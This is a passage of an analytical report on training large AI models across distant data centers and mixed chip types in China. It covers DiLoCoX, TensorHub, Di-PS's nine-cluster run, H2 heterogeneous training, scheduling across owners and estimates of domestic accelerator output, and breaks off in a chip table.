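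Their calculation shows that local updates alone are not enough on a slow network. If three clusters exchange a 100-billion-parameter model at 32 bits per number, a merge takes over an hour at 1 Gbit/s, while 500 one-second training steps take about eight minutes.

DiLoCoX made three changes to the earlier open-source version of DiLoCo:

- **Pipeline parallelism.** The older software needed the whole model to fit on each GPU. In DiLoCoX, each GPU holds only its own layers and its own part of both optimizers.
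- **Delayed merging.** While the differences from one round travel, the GPUs already train the next round. The shared model therefore receives each update one round late.
- **Compression.** DiLoCoX approximates each large table of differences by the product of two narrower ones, which halves the data, and then rounds the numbers to 4 bits. Together with 125 steps between merges, this cuts traffic by a factor of about 1,000. The software adjusts the compression and the length of the rounds during training.

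Qi and colleagues also switched off two of these changes separately to see what each cost.

| Method at 1 Gbit/s | Tokens per second | Loss after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.4 | 3.90 |
| DiLoCoX without adaptive compression | 1,168 | 4.02 |
| DiLoCoX without delayed merging | 2,197 | 4.15 |
| Full DiLoCoX | 3,728 | 4.20 |

DiLoCoX was thus 357 times as fast as ordinary training over the same link, but nobody would train a large model the ordinary way on a link that slow. Its total throughput of 3,728 tokens per second works out to about 15 trillion operations per second per GPU, roughly 5% of the A800's peak. The same GPUs would train about eight times as fast on a fast network at 40% utilization.

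The model's loss was 0.30 higher, so it gave the correct next token about a quarter less probability on average. Qi and colleagues call this drop in quality negligible, which is hard to accept. Compression accounted for more of the increase in loss than delayed merging did.

The run was also far too short to produce a useful model. It lasted 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with roughly 100 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size needs about 2.1 trillion tokens, and DiLoCoX would take 18 years to train on that many at the measured speed. 0G, which co-developed DiLoCoX, describes it as a framework and contrasts it with projects that released a model.

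A short run probably also makes local updates look worse than they are. In a smaller test, Qi and colleagues used OpenDiLoCo to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, merging its copies every 500 steps, so they merged only eight times. Its loss reached 5.37, compared with 4.06 for ordinary training.

The case for local updates at 100 billion parameters or more therefore rests mostly on extrapolation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that training over slow links is technically feasible at the scale of the largest models, but that developers who rely on it are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. These studies also don't show how local updates perform on Chinese accelerators, since Google used its own TPU chips and DiLoCoX ran on Nvidia's.

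### Sites that only generate answers

Some of the work after pre-training is much easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, a person or program scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which writing the answers took more than 90% of the time.

A site that only generates answers needs prompts and a recent copy of the model's parameters (weights). It sends back text, which is much smaller than the weights. At four bytes per token, ten thousand answers of 10,000 tokens each are about 0.4 gigabytes.

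The weights are the largest transfer, at 2 terabytes for a model with one trillion parameters. If the training site issues new weights every ten minutes, sending one copy of each update requires an average of 27 Gbit/s. A 100 Gbit/s line can deliver that copy in 160 seconds. But if eight groups of GPUs at the distant site each fetch their own copy over that line, the transfers take over 21 minutes, more than twice the ten-minute interval between updates.

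TensorHub, a system from the Chinese company ByteDance and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, avoids such repeated transfers. A central server tracks which GPUs hold which version of the weights. A GPU that needs the newest version requests a source from the server and copies the weights directly from that GPU's memory. It then becomes a source for others, so machines at the distant site can copy from a nearby GPU.

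In a test across data centers, TensorHub cut the time GPUs spent waiting for weights by a factor of up to 19. The baseline sent redundant copies over the slow link, so the figure doesn't show how close TensorHub came to single-site speed. Ye and colleagues probably used Nvidia GPUs, since their baseline in another test, with 1,024 GPUs, was Nvidia's communication library. ByteDance already uses TensorHub in production, though perhaps mostly within single data centers.

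The distant site can also keep writing answers with old weights while new ones are on the way. The training site may then learn from answers its current model would no longer give. Algorithms correct for this by scaling each answer's effect on the update by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. If an answer's probability has risen from 0.1% to 0.4%, it counts four times as much. As the old weights become more outdated, these ratios vary more widely, and a few answers can dominate an update and destabilize training.

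A method called GEPO (group expectation policy optimization), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, reduces these swings. It divides by an expected value for the whole group of answers to the same prompt, instead of each answer's probability under the old model. According to Zhang Han's slides on GEPO, training stayed stable with delays of up to 64 steps, while other methods designed for delayed data still risked becoming unstable.

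The slides present the method as a way to train models over a network of computing centers with different chips. They list Zhang's department but not the institution. The code is on Peng Cheng Laboratory's own software site, so the work almost certainly comes from that laboratory.

If each step takes ten minutes, weights delayed by 64 steps are more than ten hours old. In that time, even a 0.5 Gbit/s connection could deliver the 2 terabytes. But the GEPO result is evidence about the algorithm, and a real network would add interruptions and uneven delays.

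Answer generation is also easier to spread across distant sites because they don't depend on one another. In pre-training, each site has to combine its results with those of the others, whether every step or every hundred steps. If a site generating answers drops out, the others can continue, and only its unfinished answers are lost. Adding sites still increases the number of answers per update unless the training site updates more often.

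In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI also expects much of the computing for a very large future model to go to reinforcement learning and generating artificial training text, which are easier to spread across sites than pre-training. Scattered Chinese data centers could therefore contribute a large share of a model's total computing without exchanging gradients. They would allow a larger pre-training run only by freeing accelerators at the main site.

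## What did the Chinese run across nine clusters achieve?

The run used local updates to train a model with 100 billion parameters, about ten times the size that Google tested systematically. It processed 2.3 trillion tokens in 33 days on up to 10,112 accelerators in nine clusters, each with its own fast internal network. The clusters exchanged data over ordinary internet-protocol connections of 10 to 25 Gbit/s, and each spent at most about 6% of its time on these exchanges.

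Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) described the run in *Di-PS*, a paper for the networking conference NSDI. They work at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university. They argue that joining existing clusters is often more practical than building a huge one. They estimate that a single network for 10,000 accelerators needs about 400 switches, while ten separate networks of 1,000 accelerators need only 240 in total.

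### A shared model on CPU machines

Like Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, Di-PS merges the clusters' models centrally and lets each cluster train at its own pace. Machines called parameter servers store the shared model. Each cluster trains alone for about two hours, sends its model to these servers and downloads the merged version.

The parameter servers are CPU machines without accelerators. For a 100-billion-parameter model, they need the usual 1,600 gigabytes of memory plus at least 400 for incoming data. The production run spread this over 16 servers, each responsible for some of the layers. A separate program, the leader, controls when and where the clusters send each layer but doesn't handle the model itself.

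When the first cluster reports, the leader waits briefly so that others can join the same merge. A cluster that misses this grace period has to wait until the servers have updated the model and sent it out. Di-PS therefore looks for the grace period τ with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = τ + C × e^(−λτ)

best τ = ln(λ × C) / λ

Here C is the delay for a cluster that arrives too late, and λ is the average number of clusters arriving per second. Suppose a late cluster loses 245 seconds. If a cluster arrives every minute on average, the best grace period is 84 seconds. If nine clusters arrive evenly over two hours, one every 13 minutes, the formula gives a negative number and the leader shouldn't wait. Waiting helps mainly when similar clusters finish close together, as the five identical ones in this run may have done.

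### Rejecting unusual updates

Clusters that send their updates at different times create a problem for training. While a slow cluster works on an old copy of the model, faster ones may change the shared version several times, so the slow cluster's update is based on a version that has since been replaced. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, DiLoCo without fixed merging times failed to train properly even when the clusters' speeds differed by no more than 10%.

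Di-PS checks each update's size, meaning how far the cluster's parameters have moved from the shared ones. The leader compares this with a running average of earlier updates:

score = (size of the update − average size) / typical deviation from the average

It rejects an update whose score is more than three times the highest recent score. For example, if the highest recent score is 1.5, the limit is 4.5. If the average size is 10 and the typical deviation is 2, an update of size 14 is two deviations above the average, so it scores 2 and passes. An update of size 20 scores 5 and is discarded, and the two hours of work behind it are lost.

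The servers average the remaining updates, weighting each by the amount of text processed, and shrink the average if it exceeds a fixed size. They then apply it with momentum, as in DiLoCo.

This rule can miss a harmful update of normal size, but it worked well in the small tests, where training remained stable even when the clusters' speeds differed by up to 200%. In early experiments with clusters more than a hundred times slower than others, Li and colleagues found that the slow ones could keep producing updates that the servers never accepted, which wasted computing. They did not see this in the production run.

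### Where the 6% comes from

In each exchange, a cluster uploads its parameters, the servers update the shared model, and the cluster downloads the result. The table shows the average times in seconds and compares the total with the roughly two hours between exchanges.

| Cluster | Upload | Update | Download | Total | Share of two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (five identical clusters) | 195 | 110 | 135 | 440 | 6.1% |
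| B | 193 | 110 | 134 | 437 | 6.1% |
| C | 60 | 110 | 67 | 237 | 3.3% |
| D | 86 | 110 | 80 | 276 | 3.8% |
| E | 116 | 110 | 121 | 347 | 4.8% |

Any waiting during the grace period may add to this. The group's abstract describes the 6% as overhead compared with single-cluster training, but no single cluster trained the same model as a control. The figure is the share of time lost to exchanges and doesn't include any extra training needed to make up for merging rarely.

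The links were also somewhat faster than the stated "10 to 25 Gbit/s". Cluster C uploaded the 200-gigabyte model in 60 seconds, which requires about 27 Gbit/s, so the stated speed must apply to individual machines. Clusters C, D and E divided the model into more pipeline stages, which allowed more of their machines to send at once.

Still, a single 10 Gbit/s line per cluster would have been nearly enough. If fully used, it would carry the model in 160 seconds each way, so the whole exchange would take about as long as cluster A's. Averaged over two hours, each cluster sent only about 0.2 Gbit/s. The parameter servers were idle more than 95% of the time, so they could have served more clusters.

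With an exchange every two hours, the clusters merged only about 400 times in 33 days, so each must have processed an average of roughly 700 million tokens between merges. In the small tests, rounds of 64 or 128 steps worked best, and longer ones slowed learning. If the production run also used 64 to 128 steps, each cluster's batch was about 5 to 11 million tokens, and the combined batch was roughly 50 to 100 million. Batches that large probably reduced quality somewhat, because the best batch size grew only slowly with the number of sites in Google's tests.

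### Failures in 33 days

Each cluster regularly sends the leader a short signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is working. After three missed signals, the leader drops the cluster, which can later rejoin with the latest model. Operators can also add and remove clusters during training, and Li and colleagues counted six such planned changes. They had split the training text into far more pieces than there were clusters, so that each cluster would see a representative mix no matter how many clusters took part.

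The clusters had 41 failures, and the newest cluster, E, had 31 of them.

| Cluster | Accelerators | Peak speed per accelerator, trillion operations per second | Failures | Average days between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (five identical clusters) | 1,024 each | 370 | 3 in total | 55.0 per cluster |
| B | 896 | 370 | 1 | 33.0 |
| C | 1,472 | 224 | 4 | 7.3 |
| D | 448 | 512 | 2 | 3.0 |
| E | 2,176 | 220 | 31 | 0.9 |

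Cluster E had about one failure per five accelerator-years, the same rate as in the earlier example of 10,000 accelerators. The A clusters had one per 150 accelerator-years, which is so low that the count may leave out minor faults.

Software caused 30 of the 41 failures. The most common type, with 17 cases, was an error while accelerators were combining their results, and recovery took 42 minutes on average. Failures in the software that manages the clusters took longest to fix, at 160 minutes, because that software normally detects and repairs the other faults.

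The recovery times add up to about 49 hours. Each failure stopped only one cluster, so recovery took up less than 1% of the clusters' combined training time. If each failure had stopped all nine clusters, as in synchronous training, the same recovery times would have taken up about 6% of the 33 days, as much as exchanges took with Di-PS.

The parameter servers failed too. Three problems with the 16 model servers took about three minutes each to fix. The leader failed once, for 44 minutes, and nearly all of that was probably detection time. In deliberate failure tests with the 100-billion-parameter model, detecting a failed leader took 39 minutes and restarting it took 13 seconds. Clusters keep training while the leader is down but skip their merges.

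### How good was the model?

Li and colleagues compared their model with three open models from 2024 on benchmarks of reasoning (BBH), general knowledge in English (MMLU) and Chinese (CMMLU), reading (DROP), programming (MBPP), school mathematics (GSM8K) and choosing sensible endings for short texts (HellaSwag).

| Benchmark | Di-PS model, 100B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
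| BBH | 83.4 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 82.9 |
| MMLU | 81.4 | 79.3 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| CMMLU | 83.5 | 68.8 | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| DROP | 80.2 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 86.0 |
| MBPP | 72.0 | 66.2 | 72.6 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K | 84.5 | 83.6 | 88.3 | 83.5 |
| HellaSwag | 93.2 | 79.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 |

The run clearly produced a usable model, unlike the operators' speed tests or DiLoCoX. The model beat the smaller Llama on all seven benchmarks and the larger one on five, but it lost to Qwen on five. These scores don't measure how much the infrequent merging reduced quality, because the models also differ in size and training text. Measuring that would require training a second 100-billion-parameter model on the same text at one site.

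The scores are surprisingly high for 2.3 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion, which took more than four times as much computing. Better training text could explain the high scores, but the model may also have been trained before this run. The published algorithm begins with an "initial pretrained model", though that could be loose wording. If the 33-day run continued an earlier one, it doesn't show that Di-PS can handle the start of training, when a model changes fastest.

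### The small-model tests

Smaller experiments did include controls. Li and colleagues set up 16 small clusters of Nvidia GPUs, ranging from a pair of H800s to groups of old gaming cards. The clusters' speeds differed by up to a factor of eight. They also imitated uneven clusters by adding delays to H800s. One cluster's link ran at 1, 5 or 10 Gbit/s, and the other clusters' links ran at 10 Gbit/s.

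Di-PS processed text 1.27 to 4.67 times as fast as DiLoCo with fixed merging times, mainly because fast clusters no longer waited for slow ones. It was up to 1.6 times as fast as DiLoCo without fixed times, which also failed to train stable models. As the number of clusters grew one by one to 16, Di-PS kept over 98% of the speed they would have had with no exchange.

The quality results are harder to interpret. This table shows scores after training on 16 clusters.

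| Model and benchmark | Ordinary training | DiLoCo | Di-PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, MMLU | 27.0 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| 14 billion parameters, BBH | 69.4 | 68.4 | 72.6 |
| 14 billion parameters, MMLU | 77.1 | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| 14 billion parameters, DROP | 70.3 | 64.6 | 68.2 |

The 1-billion-parameter result gives almost no information, because random guessing scores 25 on MMLU. In a related test with four clusters, the most uneven setup got the highest MMLU score, which can only be due to chance.

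The 14-billion-parameter models are more informative. Averaged over the three benchmarks, Di-PS and ordinary training both scored 72.3, while DiLoCo scored 68.8. But these models almost certainly started from the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen3, because a model this size needs several trillion tokens of training to score 77 on MMLU, and the 128 GPUs could process only about 200,000 tokens per second, or one trillion in two months. The test therefore shows that Di-PS can continue training a good model without much damage, but it is weaker evidence about training one from scratch.

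### How large was the run?

At six operations per parameter for each token, the run's total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP, was:

6 × 100 billion × 2.3 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At full strength, the nine clusters had a combined peak of about 3,264 PFLOPS. Running at that peak for 33 days would yield 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the run achieved about 15% of that.

This understates utilization, because not all clusters took part the whole time. Multiplying each cluster's number of failures by its average time between failures gives a rough estimate of how long it participated. Clusters A and B seem to have trained for all 33 days, C and E for about four weeks, and D for only six days. Counting only those days raises utilization to about 16%. It would be higher if some clusters ran with fewer machines than at their peak.

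Meta reached 38 to 41% utilization when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, according to *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on Huawei chips. At 40% utilization, about 1,200 H100s would have finished the Chinese run in the same time as the 10,112 accelerators it used.

The links between clusters explain little of this gap. Exchanges between clusters took about 6% of the time and failures less than 1%, so most of the loss must have come from inside the clusters while they trained independently. Possible reasons include immature software, too little memory per chip and slow internal networks, which better long-distance fiber would not fix.

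### Which chips, and how far apart?

The group does not say where the clusters were. The nine clusters may not have been in nine data centers, and the five identical A clusters could have been in the same building. The run therefore doesn't prove that data centers in different provinces have trained a model together. Distance would hardly slow this method, though, because an exchange takes several minutes and even a long round trip is negligible by comparison, provided the software opens enough parallel TCP connections.

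The group also doesn't name the accelerators. It calls them NPUs, but it uses the same word for Nvidia's chips, including the H100s that trained Llama 3. The accelerators' peak speeds are a better clue. None matches the peak of an H100 or of an A100, which *ETH*, a study of training on mixed chips by Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), lists at 312 trillion operations per second. The study lists the Ascend 910B2, a version of Huawei's 910B, at 376, close to the 370 of clusters A and B. Cluster D's 512 equals the rated peak that Wccftech reported for the BR104, a GPU from the Chinese company Biren.

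These matches are only suggestive. Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the 910B, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), which cites an outside estimate of about 400.

*H2*, an earlier paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), also suggests this. Two of the researchers also worked on Di-PS. The team trained a 100-billion-parameter model with the same number and size of layers, and the paper also mentions nine clusters. They used four types of chips from different makers, without naming them, and compared each with Nvidia's A100. One had 32 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of 512 trillion operations per second, like Biren's BR104.

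The Di-PS group also left the production chips unnamed, although it named every Nvidia GPU in its small tests. Together, the evidence makes it likely that most of the 10,112 accelerators were Chinese designs, but this is an inference. The controlled comparisons with DiLoCo and ordinary training all ran on Nvidia GPUs.

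## Can chips of different makes and owners work on one model?

Chips of different makes can train one model together. In a test, more than 1,000 mixed chips were about as fast together as they were in separate groups. The published evidence for chips with different owners is a set of trial runs with at most 32 cards. Combining different chips is harder when they have to work on the same training step. Di-PS avoids much of the difficulty because each cluster trains alone with its own software, and Li and colleagues designed the merging for clusters of unequal speed.

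### What differs between makes

Tang and colleagues built H2, Shanghai AI Laboratory's software for training a model on a mix of chip types. Before combining their four unnamed chip types, they measured how fast 256 chips of each type alone trained a 100-billion-parameter model.

| Chip | Memory | Peak speed compared with Nvidia's A100 | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 GB | 0.5 to 1 times | 136.9 |
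| B | 64 GB | 0.5 to 1 times | 143.7 |
| C | 32 GB | Less than 0.5 times | 46.2 |
| D | 32 GB | 1.5 to 2 times | 99.5 |

Chip D has the highest peak speed but trained more slowly than A and B. It has so little memory that the software had to keep moving data to the server's ordinary memory and back. If training takes six operations per parameter for each token, chip D used only 10 to 13% of its peak speed. A scheduler that divided work in proportion to peak speed would give chip D far too much.

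Each maker also supplies its own software for basic operations and its own library for exchanging data between chips. These libraries usually don't work with other makers' chips. The simplest workaround is to copy data from one accelerator to the server's memory, send it from there and copy it into the other accelerator. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) started with this method, but the frequent copying kept the GPUs from reaching full speed.

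Tang and colleagues wrote a library that lets network cards directly read and write the memory of different makes of chip, which cut transfer delay about tenfold on average. But in a run on 1,408 chips, going back to the slower method made each step only 10% longer, because the chips spent most of their time computing.

Chips of different makes can also get slightly different results from the same calculation, because they add numbers in different orders and round along the way. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101.

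To see whether such differences matter, Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each type of chip and compared its loss with that of a run on the A100. The average difference ranged from 0.4% on chip A to 1.2% on chip D, within their limit of 1.5%. That limit is generous, because a 1% lower loss took about 23% more computing in Google's study of DiLoCo. But the averages don't distinguish higher losses from lower ones, so they don't show that any chip trained a worse model. A test of 300 steps also can't show whether the differences would grow over months.

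### Giving slow chips fewer layers

Synchronous training can go only as fast as the slowest group of chips. Suppose a pipeline splits a model's 60 layers evenly between two groups. For each microbatch, the fast group needs 10 milliseconds per layer and the slow group needs 20, so the fast group takes 300 milliseconds to process its 30 layers and the slow group takes 600. The pipeline then completes one microbatch every 600 milliseconds, and the fast chips are idle half the time.

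With 40 layers on the fast chips and 20 on the slow ones, both groups take 400 milliseconds, so training is 1.5 times as fast as with 30 layers on each group. The fast chips may not have enough memory for this split. If they have room for only 36 layers, the slow group has to hold 24 and takes 480 milliseconds, which still saves 60% as much time as the 40/20 split.

H2 measures the time and memory that a layer needs on each type of chip, then searches for the best way to divide the layers among the chips. In the run on 1,408 chips of types A and B, an even split made each step 26% longer than the split H2 found. The search took about 12 seconds.

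Each pipeline stage in H2 uses only one make of chip. Different makes therefore exchange only layer outputs and the gradients of those outputs, while identical chips average the gradients for each layer among themselves. This would also suit training across sites. If each site had one make of chip, the pipeline could be split at the long link between sites, which would then carry only pipeline traffic.

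The table shows the speed of two chip mixes as a share of the combined speed of their 256-chip groups running separately. On its own, each group used a batch of 2 million tokens.

| Mix | Chips | Batch of 2 million tokens | Batch enlarged with the number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 768 | 90% | 109% (6 million tokens) |
| A, B, C and D | 1,024 | 77% | 104% (8 million tokens) |

A mix of chips can exceed 100% of the separate groups' combined speed because those groups were short of memory. The first stages of a pipeline store the most intermediate results, so H2 puts the chips with the most memory there. On its own, chip B had to discard intermediate results and recompute them later. In the later stages of a mixed pipeline, it could keep them. In the best case, the mix was 16% faster than the separate groups combined.

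These gains would be hard to repeat at a much larger scale. At 2 million tokens per 256 chips, a run on 10,000 chips would need a batch of about 80 million tokens, far above the usual 1 to 10 million. The 77% is therefore a more cautious guide, although some of that loss comes from spreading a small batch over many chips and would also occur with identical chips.

### The run between Shanghai and Jinan

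In July 2025, two months after the H2 paper, Shanghai AI Laboratory announced that its DeepLink software could train one model on mixed chips in distant data centers. H2's components belong to the same software family. One example in the announcement was a 1,500-kilometer connection between Shanghai and Jinan, according to PANews' *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory releases ultra-large-scale cross-domain mixed training technology solution* (2025), which relays a Xinhua Finance report. The announcement also mentioned mixed training across centers in Beijing, Shanghai, Guizhou and other places. 周 and colleagues name China Telecom and China Unicom as the laboratory's partners.

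PANews says the models have hundreds of billions of parameters and the training was stable over long periods. It doesn't give the makes or number of chips, the capacity of the link, the training speed or the number of days. Shanghai and Jinan are about 720 kilometers apart in a straight line, so the 1,500 kilometers must be the length of the fiber, which may have taken a long detour or run in a loop.

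The H2 results make the announcement plausible. The mix of four chip types processed about 114,000 tokens per second with the larger batch. Each token's layer output takes 16 kilobytes in that model, so a pipeline crossing the link once would send about 15 Gbit/s in each direction, which an ordinary 100 Gbit/s line could carry. China Unicom's undated trial with three types of accelerators reached 85 to 90% efficiency. It may come from the same project, but too few details have been published to confirm this.

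### Four Iluvatar cards among 24 H20s

Zhou and colleagues published much more detail about a smaller test. They added four BI150 cards from the Chinese company Iluvatar to the 24 Nvidia H20s in their 2,000-kilometer experiment. A training step took 54.5 seconds, compared with 60.7 seconds on the H20s alone at one site. Total speed rose by 11%, and speed per card was 95.47% of the single-site figure.

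That percentage is less impressive than it sounds because only four cards were added. It would have been 86% even if they had contributed nothing, as long as they didn't slow down the H20s. Each BI150 card also contains two chips, and counting chips instead of cards lowers the original figure to 84%.

The two runs also used different settings. Only the mixed run overlapped transfers with computing, and it had four pipeline stages of eight chips instead of the single-site run's six stages of four. A shorter pipeline takes less time to fill and empty. With the 15 microbatches used here, 24 H20s in three stages of eight would take roughly 52 seconds per step without any Iluvatar cards. This estimate is somewhat low because it leaves out the distance and the extra traffic within larger groups. Still, the published figures don't show that the Iluvatar cards made training faster.

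The test does show that a single job can run on two makes of chip, at two sites with different owners, over 2,000 kilometers. A useful next step would be to run a job on equal numbers of both makes and compare it with runs on each make alone under the same settings.

### DeepCEE and the tests of 2026

In *SpanTrain* (2025), also circulated as *DeepCEE*, Wang, Liao and colleagues at Beihang University in Beijing group GPUs first by how well they are connected, and only then by speed. Pipeline traffic passes between these groups, and each group divides its own work among its fast and slow GPUs.

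The system also changes the order of the backward pass. For each layer, the pass computes one gradient to send back to the previous layer and another for the layer's own parameters. Other sites wait only for the gradient that is sent back, so the software computes it first and computes the parameter gradient when the GPU would otherwise be idle. When the network slows down, the system adjusts the flow of microbatches without restarting the run.

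In a simulated network, Wang and colleagues measured 1.3 to 2.8 times the throughput of existing training systems, and 1.5 to 1.7 times when the network's speed fluctuated. But the GPUs in their cross-region setup are all Nvidia models, from old data center cards to gaming cards, so they share one software system. The work addresses GPUs of unequal speed and poor links, but not incompatibility between chips of different makes.

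Software now supports a wide range of domestic chips. DeepLink's documentation lists chips from Huawei, MetaX, T-Head, Iluvatar, Biren, Cambricon and Hygon, and users need only two extra lines of code to run existing training programs on them. Training on a mixture of chips requires support for each one, but that support doesn't show how fast the mixture would be. In spring 2026, DeepLink's head, Wang Hui, still described the Chinese industry's efforts as scattered and without a common framework, according to Huanqiu's *上海人工智能实验室发布《超节点技术体系白皮书》* (2026).

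Baidu has reported 97% efficiency for mixed clusters of about 100 chips and 95% for about 1,000, according to BestHub's *How Multi‑Chip Heterogeneous Clusters Power Next‑Gen Large Model Training*. These are the company's own figures for a product it sells. Di-PS is the closest thing from 2026 to a large test of several domestic brands, if its clusters did include Huawei and Biren chips. But no two clusters in that run worked on the same training step. The AMD and Nvidia test combined chips from two makers in one job, but neither maker is Chinese.

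### One queue for several owners

Even identical chips are hard to combine if each owner sets its own priorities, prices and security rules. 周 and colleagues conclude that these barriers are becoming a greater constraint than the technical differences between chips.

Sites with separate job queues can block each other's jobs. Suppose two sites have eight free accelerators each, and two jobs each need all 16. If one site reserves its eight for the first job while the other reserves its eight for the second, both jobs wait forever and all 16 accelerators sit idle.

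周 and colleagues propose a shared queue so that all parts of a job can start together across sites. A program at each site reports the order of waiting jobs, the free capacity and what each job needs. A central coordinator sets one order for all sites, and the local programs rearrange their queues to match. The coordinator can order jobs to keep the most chips busy, finish the most jobs or meet a deadline, and each goal may produce a different order.

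This works only if owners let an outside program rearrange their queues. A city that built a data center for local companies may not want those companies to wait while its chips run a job from elsewhere. National dispatch is not yet ready to settle such conflicts. In June 2026, Peng Cheng Laboratory was still developing the command center for large computing tasks, according to Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026).

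Setting prices is also difficult. In H2's mix of four chip types, chip C made up a quarter of the chips but 11% of the combined speed, with each type measured separately. If all owners received the same hourly rate per chip, the customer would overpay for chip C. If owners were paid for work done, they would have to agree on who bears the cost when one site's chips wait for another's.

Sites that planned their networks separately may use the same internal addresses, so 周 and colleagues wrap each packet in an outer one that carries a number identifying the customer. Their gateways also check that each RDMA connection is authorized, because RDMA lets a distant machine write directly into a server's memory. These measures keep customers' traffic apart, but they don't stop a site's owner from copying the part of the model on its machines.

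### When one owner takes its chips back

Data centers often let an urgent job evict a less important one, which is called preemption. 周 and colleagues propose joint preemption for jobs spread over several sites. Because one site may rank its users from "NormalUser" to "Administrator" and another from "VIP 0" to "VIP 3", the system first translates these ranks into a common scale. Each site then reports whether it has lower-ranked work it could evict. Evictions begin only when all the sites needed for the new job are ready, since otherwise one site might evict a customer's work for a job that still can't start.

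The same system has to handle evictions of the large job itself. If one site withdraws from a pipeline, the model is missing that site's layers and can't process any text. With data parallelism, the other sites could continue with a smaller batch, but the software would first have to regroup them. In the proposed design, all remaining sites release their chips as soon as one part of the job is evicted. The job then returns to the queue and later resumes from a saved copy.

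If ten owners contribute to a run and each takes its chips back once every 30 days on average, the run loses a site about every three days. If finding a replacement takes a day, all the chips sit idle for a quarter of the time. Moving the missing layers is much faster, provided another site has a recent copy. Half of a 100-billion-parameter model and its training records is 800 gigabytes, which takes about a minute to send at 100 Gbit/s.

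Local-update training copes with withdrawals much better, but it would still need enough owners to stay in the run for most of its duration.

### Have owners lent chips to a large run?

There is little evidence that chips of different makes and owners have worked together on one model. In August 2025, 周 and colleagues wrote that earlier Chinese trials had addressed distance and differences between chips, but not differences in ownership. They knew about the run between Shanghai and Jinan, so they evidently didn't count China Telecom's and China Unicom's participation as pooling between owners. Their own test combined chips from different owners, but it used at most 32 cards in an experimental setup.

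Later announcements are mostly about platforms. In Xinmin Evening News' *“三个盒子”释放算力最大潜能* (2025), 郜 reported that the company Infinigence presented a service at a July 2025 conference in Shanghai that combines scattered chips with a medium-sized cluster for reinforcement learning. This would suit chips with different owners if the scattered sites only generate answers, since losing one site wouldn't stop the training run. 郜 doesn't mention a completed model.

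In March 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory launched a DeepLink platform connected to major Chinese supercomputing and AI centers, and invited owners to build up computing capacity together. In *上海人工智能实验室发布超智融合算力平台* (2026), 程 and 董 say the platform is for scientific research and don't mention a large training run.

Some owners have a reason to lend their chips. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, finds that some AI data centers are used much more than others, and that those built by local governments or state-owned companies in particular could be better used. But the institute expects large models to be trained on single clusters of 10,000 accelerators. It gives smaller centers the job of running models, and of training or fine-tuning models with up to roughly 10 billion parameters.

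A laboratory training a large model across several owners' sites could avoid most of these problems by renting whole clusters for the entire run, as developers already do at single sites. It would then control the queues, and the owners would have no right to take chips back before the run ended. Joint queues and preemption matter mainly when a laboratory uses chips that are free for only a few days.

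## How many domestic accelerators exist, and how many stand at one site?

By the end of 2026, Chinese companies will have made roughly 4.7 million domestic accelerators. The largest cluster known to have trained a model on them has 50,000. Many of the 4.7 million are slow or designed to run finished models. Those best suited to training are mostly Huawei's Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, which have a combined peak speed of about one million Nvidia H100s.

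### Output and stock

Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) attributes these figures to the market research company IDC. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) puts shipments from all makers at about 2.008 million. Multiplying that total by IDC's market shares gives about 140,000 chips from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head, 100,000 from Cambricon, 80,000 from Baidu's Kunlunxin and 60,000 from Hygon.

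Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. To reach the 2026 figure, Huawei would have to make many more in the second half of the year than in the first, as it seems to have done in 2025.

Other estimates for 2025 are close, but they aren't independent. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projected 805,000, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI bases its Huawei sales data on estimates from such outside analysts, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's data.

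JP Morgan's forecast for 2026 was lower. It expected Huawei to get 800,000 to 850,000 dies (pieces of silicon) of about 700 square millimeters each from Chinese factories, according to 3DTested. Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million chips of the new 950 series, which would need silicon equal to about 1.2 million such dies.

The table combines ChinaTalk's cumulative count of chips made through about the end of 2025 with estimates for 2026. For Huawei's rivals, the 2026 estimates are double their first-half shipments.

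| Chip or maker | Made through 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Peak speed relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | None | 34% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 430,000 | 77% |
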